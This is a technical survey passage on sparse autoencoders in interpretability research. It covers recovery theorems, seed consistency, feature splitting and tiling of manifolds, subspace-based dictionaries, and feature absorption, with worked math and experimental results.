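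The independence condition fails when several features share a small subspace. If seven directions for the days of the week lie in a plane, any three of them are linearly dependent, so the condition holds only for k = 1. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case with synthetic data in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They placed 80 features in general position in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a shared plane, summed eight features at a time, and trained TopK SAEs from several random seeds. The SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 reappeared with a different seed only about 25% of the time, although the SAEs did find the shared plane.

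Language also limits which features occur together and how independently they occur. Specific concepts imply general ones, and words related to the same topic tend to appear together. The probabilistic theorems assume there is no such dependence, and the theorem of Hillar and Sommer assumes that no feature requires another to be present.

### What the loss requires of a pair of latents

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) examines what every optimal dictionary must have in common, without assumptions about how the data arose. The analysis uses the loss with a penalty on |zᵢ| and non-negative codes, and it leaves out the encoder, so each input gets the best code available. At an optimum, no small change to the codes can lower the loss, which restricts how the cosine between two latents can relate to the way they fire.

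For two latents that are sometimes both off, Dorrell's condition reduces to

ρ ≥ 1 − M/m

Here ρ is the cosine between the two decoder directions, m is the second latent's average coefficient over all inputs, and M is its largest coefficient on inputs where the first latent is off. The condition must also hold with the two latents swapped. If each latent sometimes reaches at least twice its average while the other is off, the right-hand side is −1 or less, and any cosine is allowed. Sparse features that vary independently satisfy the condition easily, as do mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", if each is absent from at least half the inputs.

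Now let the first latent be "dog" and the second "labrador". The second never fires while the first is off, so M is zero and the condition becomes ρ ≥ 1, which only identical directions satisfy. This is because the penalty on each labrador is 2 for two perpendicular latents at strength 1, but only 1.41 for one latent along their sum. The loss is therefore lower when the "labrador" latent includes the dog direction and the "dog" latent stays off for labradors, which is feature absorption.

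If a language model represents "dog" and "labrador" as separate directions that add together, this result means that the true dictionary isn't an optimum of this loss, so neither longer training nor a better optimiser will lead to it.

Dorrell derives a similar condition for features missing from the dictionary. A missing feature can stay in the reconstruction error if it varies widely while each latent is off. But if the dictionary has a "dog" latent and no "labrador" latent, the optimal "dog" direction includes some of the labrador direction, even if the two true directions are perpendicular.

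Given enough latents, the loss can be minimized by giving each data point its own latent. Any input that activates two latents with different directions has a lower loss if a single latent points straight at it instead. Inputs on the same ray from the SAE's bias vector can share a latent, and inputs within a distance λ of the bias vector need none. Sparsity therefore helps select the true directions only when the dictionary is too small to have a latent for each combination of them.

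Dorrell tested the theory on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. None of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs formed by its 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated the pairwise condition on OpenWebText, the SAE's training data. English Wikipedia produced no violations either, but French and German Wikipedia and code did. For example, a latent for French loan words fired widely on French text, including every time a latent for "as" or "like" fired. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell tested only pairs and sampled sets of up to 100 latents. Passing them is evidence that a dictionary suits the loss and the data, but not that its directions are the model's own, since a dictionary with absorbed features passes where the true one would fail.

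### Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, conclude that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. Their SAE has tied weights, no bias and no sparsity penalty. In one example, features 2 and 3 have opposite directions, and feature 1 is perpendicular to both. The true strengths of features 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. An SAE with exactly the right directions produces the code (0.5, 0.2, 0), so feature 1 appears to be the strongest when it is the weakest. They call this feature shrinking. In more severe cases, which they call feature vanishing, features disappear from the code altogether, as the three equally active features 120° apart did earlier.

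Their theorem about the directions is too broad. It states that the true directions minimise the loss when overlapping features form opposite pairs or polygons, provided the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features. But with three features 120° apart and four latents, an SAE whose directions are two opposite pairs along the axes reconstructs every point in the plane exactly. With the three true directions, the reconstruction has half the correct length when two features are active at strength 1.

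A second theorem covers the limit in which features become so rare that almost every non-empty input contains exactly one. The true directions then minimise the loss if no two of them have a positive cosine. At most 2d directions can satisfy this (4,608 in the Gemma example), so the theorem can't apply to 16,384 features there. Cui and colleagues also claim that the solution is unique if the SAE has one latent per feature. But with 2d features, the true directions must be d perpendicular opposite pairs, and a plain ReLU SAE reconstructs equally well with any rotation of them.

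Their account of why reconstruction is a poor guide to the code holds up better. Let V be the matrix of true directions, a the true strengths, z the code and r = a − z the error in the code. If the decoder equals V, then

(squared error of the activation) − (squared error of the code) = rᵀ(VᵀV − I)r

VᵀV is the Gram matrix of the true directions. If the directions are perpendicular, the error in the code equals the error in the activation. If not, a large error in the code may produce only a small error in the activation. When all three features in the 120° example are active at strength 1, the reconstruction is perfect but the code has a squared error of 3.

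As a remedy, Cui and colleagues weight the error in each entry of the activation before squaring it, with smaller weights for entries that mix more features. Since nobody knows how many features an entry mixes, they use variance as a stand-in. On synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, this reduced the error in the code when the features were not very sparse. On Pythia-160M, it raised the automatic interpretability score in all 12 layers, by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points (3.8 on average). SAEs trained on random networks also get good automatic interpretability scores, so the improvement is weak evidence of better recovery. Weights also cannot remove the ambiguity completely, because the weighted Gram matrix still has rank at most d.

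Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, reach a more positive conclusion with a different training algorithm. In their statistical model, each activation is a sum of a limited number of true features with non-negative strengths, and there can be more features than dimensions. Their algorithm adjusts each latent's bias during training so that the latent fires about as often as intended. They prove that the algorithm recovers every true feature when the data follow their model, and they describe this as the first such guarantee for an SAE training algorithm. A practical variant, which gives different groups of latents different target frequencies, matched the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction on Qwen2.5-1.5B and learned more consistent features across runs than TopK.

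These theorems are compatible. Shi and colleagues point out that recovery guarantees depend on the type of decoder, the distribution of feature values and the permitted error, and that bounds that seem to conflict often differ in one of these. Chen and colleagues prove that an SAE can find the true features in data of a certain kind, but whether a language model's activations are of that kind is still an empirical question.

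### The space in which error is measured

Weighting the reconstruction error is equivalent to measuring it in a stretched space. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, study a stretch that networks apply themselves. The readout is the final linear map from activations to output scores, and it amplifies some directions more than others. If σⱼ is the amplification of direction j and eⱼ the error along it, the squared error in the output scores is

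σ₁²e₁² + σ₂²e₂² + …

If the readout multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error along the first contributes 10,000 times as much to the squared error in the output scores as an equal error along the second. An SAE trained on those scores therefore uses its latents mainly for the first direction.

The scores contain the same information as the unscaled activations, except for the directions that the readout ignores. The choice between them wouldn't matter in Hillar and Sommer's setting, because an invertible stretch preserves both zero reconstruction error and linear independence. The choice matters for trained SAEs because they leave some reconstruction error and because the stretch also changes the encoder's inputs.

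Xiao and Wilson tested this with 16 random directions in eight dimensions, two of them active in each sample. The largest amplification was 100 times the smallest. They measured recovery by the average cosine between matched learned and true directions, over 12 seeds.

| Space in which the features were generated | SAE trained on unscaled activations | SAE trained on output scores |
|---|---|---|
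| Unscaled activations | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Output scores | 0.48 | 0.84 |

Training worked best in the space where the features were generated. Removing the scaling helped in one case and did equal harm in the other, with the same readout weights in both. The experiment is small, with 2,048 samples per run, but it suggests a problem for language models. Someone who trains an SAE on raw activations assumes that ordinary distance in that space gives each feature a suitable weight, and nobody knows in which space a language model's features would be "generated".

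On three language models, SAEs trained without the scaling reconstructed the unscaled activations better in all 18 settings, while SAEs trained on the scores reconstructed the scores better in 17 of them. Each kind did best on roughly the error it was trained to reduce, so reconstruction error can't be used to tell which space is right.

### Agreement between random seeds

When the true features are unknown, researchers can at least check whether separate training runs learn the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed for the initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared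 if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 latents for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Even when nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while more latents or a higher K reduced it. The cosine threshold of 0.7 is also lenient, since it allows angles of up to about 45°.

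Other measurements look more favourable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language models, but their score is an average similarity between matched latents rather than a percentage of latents shared. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time. They also used a threshold of 0.7, but compared only decoder directions. They then measured how agreement depends on the type of SAE:

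| Type of SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Latents that reappear in at least 95% of runs | Latents that reappear in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty on \|zᵢ\| | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs are more consistent than TopK SAEs. But ReLU SAEs reconstruct worst, and their sparsity penalty shrinks the coefficients, so consistency is only one of several things to want from an SAE.

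Disagreement between training runs proves that a single run doesn't provide a complete and unique list of features, but latents missing from other runs may still be true features. If a layer has more true features than the SAE has latents, two runs can each find a different subset of them. Paulo and Belrose found that some latents with no match in another run had clear descriptions that predicted their firing well, though unmatched latents scored lower on average than shared ones.

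Two runs can also describe the same subspace with different directions, as the rotation argument would suggest. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of one SAE lay largely in the same lower-dimensional subspace as those of another. Removing the unstable latents did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because the unstable ones fire less often. Their synthetic example shows that a shared subspace can cause such instability, but they don't claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

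Two decoder directions that match may still have different effects on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies the image model DINOv2, therefore recommends reporting how many matched pairs also pass a test on the model's output. A larger share passed in layer 11 than in layer 6.

Agreement across seeds is some evidence that a latent reflects the trained network. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, even though automatic descriptions of them could still score well. But agreement can't reveal an error that every run shares. If the loss favours a "dog" latent that stays off for labradors, SAEs with different seeds should all tend to learn it. They will also share any distortion from a wrongly set L0.

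## How one feature is split over several directions

A wider SAE often has several latents where a narrower one has a single latent. Bricken and colleagues named this feature splitting in 2023. Their smallest dictionary had one latent for base64 text, and a larger one had the three described earlier. Of those three, one fired mostly on digits, another mostly on letters, and the third on strings that decode to ordinary text.

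Splitting can happen for two reasons. A category may divide into subcategories that the language model distinguishes, which plausibly explains the base64 latents. Or a feature may have more than one dimension, like a position on the circle of weekdays, and the SAE may represent it with many single directions, each covering a small region, which researchers call tiling.

A category with three real subcategories should stop splitting once each has a latent, and the boundaries between the latents then match those between the subcategories. Tiling a continuous feature has no such natural end. If all points on a circle are equally common, rotating the whole set of tiles changes neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity, so two training runs can cut the circle in different places. These cuts come from the SAE and need not correspond to anything in the language model, so anyone who reads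 the dictionary as a list of features may mistake them for structure in the model.

### How many directions a circle needs

Suppose a feature's activations lie on a circle of radius t, and the SAE may use only one latent at a time, with a non-negative coefficient. If an activation is at an angle θ from the nearest decoder direction, the best coefficient is t cos θ, and the part left over has length t sin θ. To keep the relative error at or below ε, θ can't exceed arcsin ε. Each direction therefore covers an arc of width 2 arcsin ε, and the arcs have to add up to a full circle:

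N ≥ 2π / (2 arcsin ε) = π / arcsin ε

For ε = 0.1, this gives 31.4, so the SAE needs 32 directions for a two-dimensional feature. If they are evenly spaced, neighbours are 11.25° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.98. For ε = 0.01, the SAE needs 315 directions. If coefficients could be negative, it would need half as many, or 16 for ε = 0.1, because each direction would also cover the opposite arc.

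The number rises quickly with dimension. If the feature fills the surface of a sphere in three dimensions, the same argument with areas instead of arcs gives about 400 directions for ε = 0.1, and in four dimensions it gives about 4,700. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. For a feature with m dimensions and at most k latents active for it at once, the number of directions is at least

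C × (1/ε)^((m − k)/k)

where C doesn't depend on ε. With k = 1, each extra dimension multiplies the number by roughly 1/ε. Once k reaches m, the growth disappears, because m perpendicular directions (each paired with its opposite if coefficients can't be negative) reconstruct every point exactly.

The bound requires good accuracy at every point and assumes that the feature fills at least a patch of the sphere, which many real features may not do. A helix, for example, spans three dimensions but is only a curve, so the number of tiles needed to cover it grows like 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

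An SAE also isn't restricted to one latent per feature, so the bound doesn't by itself predict tiling in practice. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this with synthetic activations in 768 dimensions, each the sum of four features out of 256. The features had between 1 and 16 dimensions. Tiling appeared only when the limit on active latents was too low for the feature's dimension. With 64 active latents, a TopK SAE used 31.8 latents for a typical 16-dimensional feature and 8.1 for a four-dimensional one. That is about two per dimension, as expected from pairs of opposite directions without tiling. With 32 active latents, the four-dimensional features still took about 8 latents, but the 16-dimensional ones took 646.8, and the share of their variance that the SAE explained fell from 92.6% to 47.1%.

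### Why a sparsity penalty favours extra directions

A penalty on |zᵢ| can favour tiling even when the number of latents is unlimited. With two perpendicular features, a third latent along their sum lowers the penalty on inputs that contain both, as the previous section showed. Nearly every point in a multi-dimensional feature is a mixture of the basis directions, so extra latents can lower the penalty in the same way almost everywhere.

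Dalili and Mahdavi prove that an extra direction can lower the loss for a feature whose activations are spread evenly over a sphere. They start with a dictionary that contains a true basis, meaning perpendicular directions that span exactly the feature's subspace, and give each activation the coefficients that minimize its loss. The loss is half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The penalty shrinks each active coefficient by λ, so an activation at 45° between two basis directions leaves an error of λ along each of them. A unit-length direction along the diagonal has an inner product of √2·λ with this error. Switching on a new latent lowers the loss if this inner product is greater than λ, so adding the diagonal direction lowers the loss.

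If any other unit direction in the subspace has coordinates c₁, c₂, … in the basis, its inner product is λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + …) on inputs whose coordinates have the same signs. The sum in brackets is greater than 1 for every unit direction outside the basis, so adding any such direction lowers the average loss, even though the basis already spans the subspace. If the dictionary has a fixed size and contains the basis plus some exact duplicates, slightly rotating a duplicate also lowers the loss.

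This proof leaves out the encoder, which matters here. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* trained ReLU SAEs on points from a single circle, with a penalty on |zᵢ|. (A "manifold" is a curved, low-dimensional shape such as this circle.) The total loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents grew, until there were dozens, each firing on a shorter arc. But when the points varied in strength as well as angle, with distances from the centre between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs didn't tile in this way and the loss levelled off early.

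A likely reason is that the arc over which a ReLU latent fires widens as the feature gets stronger. Suppose a latent fires when the input's inner product with its encoder direction exceeds 0.45. At a strength of 0.5, it fires within 26° of that direction, but at a strength of 2 it fires within 77°. An SAE with optimal codes wouldn't have this problem, which is why the theorem doesn't cover it. Real features probably vary in strength, so the danger may be smaller for them than in the toy circle, where the radius is fixed.

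Dalili and Mahdavi also counted how many latents different SAEs used to represent a noisy circle in 64 dimensions, with dictionaries of 256 latents. In the first version of their paper, the ReLU and gated SAEs each used 36 latents, TopK used 44, JumpReLU used 12 and BatchTopK used 10. Their own design, which learns groups of directions, used a single group of rank 2.

The experiment confirms that ordinary SAEs can break one feature into dozens of pieces, but neither proof explains the TopK result, which was the highest of the five. TopK has no penalty on |zᵢ|, and Dalili and Mahdavi say their analysis doesn't establish that TopK training must produce a fragmented dictionary. In a later version of the experiment, the TopK SAE could keep four latents active, which is enough to reconstruct a circle exactly from two pairs of opposite directions. Spare capacity may be part of the explanation,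 since the 256 latents had very little else to represent.

### Whether tiling uses up real dictionaries

The more latents an SAE uses for tiles, the fewer it has for other features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* models training as allocating latents among features. Feature i occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and giving it n latents reduces its loss to n^−β. If β is large, a few latents are enough, but if β is small, the SAE keeps benefiting from finer tiles.

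If β is greater than α, the number of features the SAE learns grows in proportion to its width. If β is less than α, the number grows only as the width to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α), so the ratio of features learned to latents tends to zero. A single manifold feature can cause this. In a simulation where only the most frequent feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent, an SAE with 100 million latents learned about 3 million features.

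Nobody knows α or β for a language model, and the work explicitly leaves open whether real SAEs are in the bad regime. Its analysis also assumes that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent represents only one feature.

The decoder directions offer some indirect evidence, because fine tiling should produce near-duplicates. Neighbours in the 32-direction circle, for example, have a cosine of 0.98. The Gemma Scope SAEs discussed earlier have very few neighbours that close, which makes fine tiling of many low-dimensional features unlikely there, though the Inception-v1 SAEs have many more. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped similar decoder directions in published SAEs and divided the number of directions in each cluster by the number of dimensions that hold 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral-7B and 2.18 for GPT-2, which is mild redundancy compared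 with the ratio of 16 for a circle covered by 32 directions. Both measurements could still miss coarse tiles or tiles of a high-dimensional feature, because their directions lie further apart.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, say that an SAE "captures" a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it. They prove that an idealised decoder does this if the dictionary contains directions that span the manifold's subspace, those directions are distinct enough from the rest, and the reconstruction error is low. The test for distinctness is the coherence test from the previous section, with k now the number of dimensions the manifold spans, so a circle (k = 2) needs a mutual coherence below one third.

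Bhalla and colleagues trained an SAE with 512 latents on synthetic data made of sparse mixtures of known manifolds in 128 dimensions. It came closest to capture when about four latents were active per input. With fewer active, the manifolds were split across unrelated latents. With more, many redundant latents fired at each point and each became less specific, which they call dilution. They report that SAEs trained on language models end up in a mixture of capture and tiling that resembles dilution. So too tight a limit on active latents can fragment a feature, but loosening the limit doesn't reliably produce one clean group of latents per feature.

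The language model seems to use these manifolds. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found smooth manifolds for ages, temperatures, days and colours. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, the probabilities of the model's answers changed gradually too. If an SAE latent's decoder direction points at one stretch of such a curve, that stretch may describe well when the latent fires, but adding more of the direction pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

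### Why no dictionary size is privileged

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that splitting doesn't end at any SAE width. If it did, an SAE of that width would be the natural one to interpret. The paper supports this with two experiments on SAEs for GPT-2 small that have between 768 and 98,304 latents. A canonical set of units would have to be complete, and its members would have to be atomic, meaning they don't break down into simpler ones.

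The first experiment, stitching, tests completeness by inserting latents from a larger SAE (1,536 latents) into a smaller one (768 latents). Inserted latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE mostly reduced the reconstruction error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Latents with a closer match mostly increased the error, because the old and new latents both fired and the reconstruction overshot. Those latents helped only when they replaced their counterparts. A larger SAE therefore contains both new features and reworked versions of old ones.

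The second experiment tests whether the latents of a larger SAE are atomic by training another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on its 49,152 decoder directions. The meta-SAE has 2,304 latents, about four of which are active per direction. It explained about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and many of the decompositions made sense. For example, the direction of a latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of the parts also resembled latents in smaller SAEs.

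The stitching result is stronger evidence than the meta-SAE result. The Einstein direction contains a "scientist" component, but Einstein could still be a separate feature, because a language model may store related features in similar directions, as in the earlier example of "dog" and "cat" with a shared "animal" part. The meta-SAE also left about 45% of the variance unexplained, which could be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, or could be error. The experiment shows that a wide SAE's decoder directions have common structure, but it can't determine whether the network uses the specific features or their broader components.

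Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, take the opposite view. Under assumptions much like those of Hillar and Sommer, they prove that no exact dictionary uses fewer features per input than the atomic one, and that any exact dictionary with fewer directions must use at least twice as many features on some input. They also prove a "recovery principle", which says that an SAE too small for all the atoms approximately recovers the most common ones if it has suitable sparsity and a loss close enough to the optimum. As the SAE grows, it should keep those and add rarer ones.

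One argument that combinations wouldn't be better for a small dictionary uses the example of a tree next to a pavement. If the two always appeared together, a single word for both would save space. But describing a tree on its own would then take that word plus another to cancel the pavement, so separate words are better once each thing appears alone often enough.

To test the principle, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on two models that embed whole texts, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They used wider dictionaries, of up to 131,072 latents, as proxies for the unknown atoms. About 70% of the latents in an SAE with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every one of the five larger SAEs. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text. With principal component analysis instead of SAEs, most pairs had no matches, and the highest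 share was 15%.

They also looked at hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, in which a parent feature is active whenever one of its children is. At every level, recovery was best in one of the two largest SAEs, with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. In some cases a parent became harder to find as the SAE grew and then returned at a larger width. This challenges the idea that wider SAEs only replace general latents with specific ones. It also suggests that a parent lost to splitting or absorption (explained in the next section) may return in a wider SAE.

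The evidence for persistence is less decisive. It comes from embeddings of whole texts, and a language model's activations for single tokens may behave differently. Matching dictionaries by direction alone also can't rule out tiling. Suppose one SAE covers a circle with 32 evenly spaced tiles and a larger one uses 64. Every old direction then has a new one within 2.8°, a cosine of 0.999, though neither set consists of atoms. Comparing when latents fire is stricter. In this example, the new latent fires on only half of the old one's arc, which gives an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false detections) of 0.67. Peng and colleagues define recovery both by direction and by when latents fire.

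The stitching result and the recovery principle can both be true. Peng and colleagues expect small SAEs to be incomplete, and their 70% figure allows for many latents that change with width. But even if atoms exist, a researcher with one SAE can't tell which latents will persist. Training a second, wider SAE and keeping only the latents that match in both direction and firing would be a reasonable precaution, though it would take a lot of compute.

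### Learning subspaces instead of single directions

An alternative for features with several dimensions is to let one unit of the SAE have several directions. The SAE then selects which groups of latents to activate, and it can use every direction in an active group without extra penalty. This removes the incentive to tile the group's subspace.

Grouping latents didn't work well at first. The blog post *Negative Results on Group SAEs* describes a test on 1,600 synthetic circles in 200 dimensions, with 16 active on average. Ordinary SAEs with 12,800 and 25,600 latents found the right planes. Four latents per circle would have been enough, but both SAEs used more, and the larger used about twice as many as the smaller. When the researchers trained groups of two latents instead, each group learned two copies of the same direction. An extra penalty fixed that, but several groups still shared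 each plane. On layer 7 of GPT-2, both kinds of SAE needed many latents to span the planes for weekdays and months, although the grouped latents tended to fire on several neighbouring months instead of just one.

Dalili and Mahdavi had more success with SASA (subspace-aware sparse autoencoder), which arranges its decoder directions in groups, keeps the groups whose codes have the largest norm, and switches off the rest. A penalty discourages each group from using more dimensions than it needs. They prove that for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, with one active group and a small enough penalty, every optimum sends almost all activations to the same group, which spans the feature's subspace. The proof doesn't cover activations that contain several features at once. In the synthetic test where a TopK SAE needed 646.8 latents for a 16-dimensional feature, SASA needed 2.1 groups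 of eight directions, close to the minimum of two.

An experiment on GPT-2 compared SASA with three ordinary SAE designs. All four had 24,576 decoder directions and about 120 active latents, and were trained on 300 million tokens. SASA grouped its directions into 4,096 sets of six. The main test was whether the units that detect a family of concepts, such as weekdays, also show which member is present. A classifier using one SASA group identified the member 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a classifier using up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE.

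That comparison somewhat favours SASA. The families have up to 16 members, and an SAE with a separate latent for each month can't represent all 12 with six latents. When the limit was 24 directions, the gap shrank to 94.8% against 86.7%. SASA also reconstructed slightly worse (98.7% against 99.6–99.7% on a measure of how well GPT-2's predictions are preserved), and automatic descriptions were less accurate at predicting when its groups fired than when ordinary latents fired.

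In Mistral-7B, removing the part of an activation that lay in the month group's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing other subspaces of the same size changed it by less than two percentage points. So the month group's subspace affects the model's output, but the test didn't compare SASA with an ordinary SAE.

Block-sparse featurizers use the same idea under another name. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues tested three versions in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) on sums of synthetic manifolds, including circles, spheres and tori. They matched each manifold to the one block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the manifold's variance that block reconstructed. The blocks scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the ceiling of 0.99, while a TopK SAE scored about 0.53. An ordinary SAE can hardly do well on this test, because one direction can't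 reconstruct a circle.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) made the comparison fairer by grouping an ordinary SAE's latents after training, based on when they fired. The data had 128 features in 128 dimensions, half straight lines and half curved manifolds, with four active at a time. The table gives the average share of a feature's variance that its best-matching unit reconstructed.

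| Method | Features fire independently | Features fire together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary SAE, grouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping latents afterwards recovers a good part of the advantage when features fire independently, so an ordinary SAE already contains much of the structure, spread over its latents. Grouping works less well when features are correlated, because the methods then tend to put latents of different features that often occur together in the same group.

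Jerpelea and Ananthram found that some manifolds were still split between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. The two blocks usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of the same manifold. Which features split varied with the random seed, and each feature had a single block in at least one of ten runs, so none was impossible to recover.

One remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the featurizer chooses its active blocks. It goes through them from strongest to weakest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one already chosen. Because only one of two overlapping blocks can then fire on a given input, each has to learn to reconstruct the whole feature alone. If their overlap passes a second, higher threshold, the block that has been chosen over the other more often permanently excludes it. On correlated data, the fraction of manifolds that a single block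 recovered well rose from 0.77 to 0.90.

That improvement was all measured on synthetic data, with a block size that suited the manifolds. When Jerpelea and Ananthram mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions, features settled in blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there. With only three-dimensional blocks, up to three unrelated linear features could end up in one block. SASA may have a similar problem. One of its GPT-2 groups responds to days, months, years and seasons, which could be a single feature for time or several features that share a group.

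The rotation argument from the previous section also applies within a group, so only the group's subspace can plausibly represent something in the network, not its separate decoder directions. In the image models DINOv3 and CLIP, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features were still split among several blocks, so they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect on the concepts they tested.

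## How correlated features change the learned directions

When some features tend to occur together, or tend not to, an SAE can learn wrong directions even if every true feature has a single direction and all of these directions are perpendicular. In feature absorption, the latent for a specific feature adds the direction of a more general feature to its own, and the general latent stops firing where the specific one fires. In feature hedging, a latent mixes in part of another feature because the SAE has too few latents to represent both.

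### The cost of coding a parent and a child

Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" along a unit vector p and the word "short" along a perpendicular unit vector c. (In this section p is a direction, not the number of latents.) Since "short" always starts with S, c never occurs without p, which makes p the parent feature and c its child. If each has strength 1 when present, the activation is p for other words that start with S and p + c for "short". Two latents can reconstruct both inputs perfectly in more than one way:

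| | Separate directions | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | p and c | p and (p + c)/√2 |
| Code for p | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for p + c | (1, 1) | (0, √2) |
| Active latents on p + c | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of coefficients on p + c | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Each time "short" appears, absorption reduces the number of active latents by one and the sum of coefficients by 0.59, and it has no disadvantage on other inputs. The encoder can easily produce this code, because a parent latent with encoder direction p − c has a reading of 1 on p and 0 on p + c.

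The parent latent's decoder direction is still exactly right, but the latent doesn't fire on "short". Someone who looked at the inputs on which it fires would see only words that start with S and would have no reason to suspect the omission. The child latent fires correctly, but its decoder direction is 45° away from c. The plain inner product of p + c with the parent's decoder direction is still 1, which is correct, but a Gram-matrix correction would change it to zero, as a later section explains.

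Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave absorption its name and proved that the loss falls all the way from the first solution to the second. They gave the child latent the decoder column c + δp and the parent latent the encoder direction p − δc, with δ between 0 and 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the coefficients on p + c are 1 − δ and 1, so their sum falls from 2 to 1. Their decoder column grows longer as δ increases, which makes absorption look cheaper than it is. With a column of length 1, the sum is

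(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This also falls throughout, from 2 to √2, so their conclusion holds under the usual normalisation. Gradient descent with a penalty on |zᵢ| can therefore move from the true directions to absorption without first increasing the loss. A penalty on the number of active latents does not fall gradually in this way, because both latents stay active until δ reaches 1.

To test this, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair, even though the child was no more frequent than before. It still recovered the other two features.

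### Partial absorption

Full absorption requires a fixed ratio between the parent's and child's strengths, since one decoder direction can't represent different mixtures. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the child latent contributed the child feature plus about 0.78 of the parent, and the parent latent supplied the rest. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent's coefficient was only 0.22, so here it is a poor measure of the parent's strength even when the latent fires. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, the child latent covered all of it and the parent latent switched off.

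The hierarchy doesn't have to be strict either. In another test, 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent. The parent latent's coefficient fell from 1 to 0.67 when the child was also present, and the child latent's direction was about 18° off. This is milder than full absorption, but far more pairs of concepts are likely to have this looser relationship.

Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no penalty on |zᵢ|. The data had 12 features, with 2.14 active on average, but the SAE could use only two latents per input. Fully absorbing the one child feature lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, within the limit. The test shows that absorption can help a TopK-style SAE when latents are scarce, but not that it would occur if K were high enough for every active feature.

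### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B using first letters, because they could check the first letter of every token. Their prompts listed some words with their first letters and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each of the 26 letters, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on one direction, on the activations for that last word. They then treated the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to each probe as the detector for that letter.

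They did this for all the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents on the model's main activations, and no SAE classified first letters as well as the probes. The detectors in SAEs with a low L0 rarely fired on wrong letters but missed many right ones, while those in SAEs with a high L0 missed few right letters but often fired on wrong ones.

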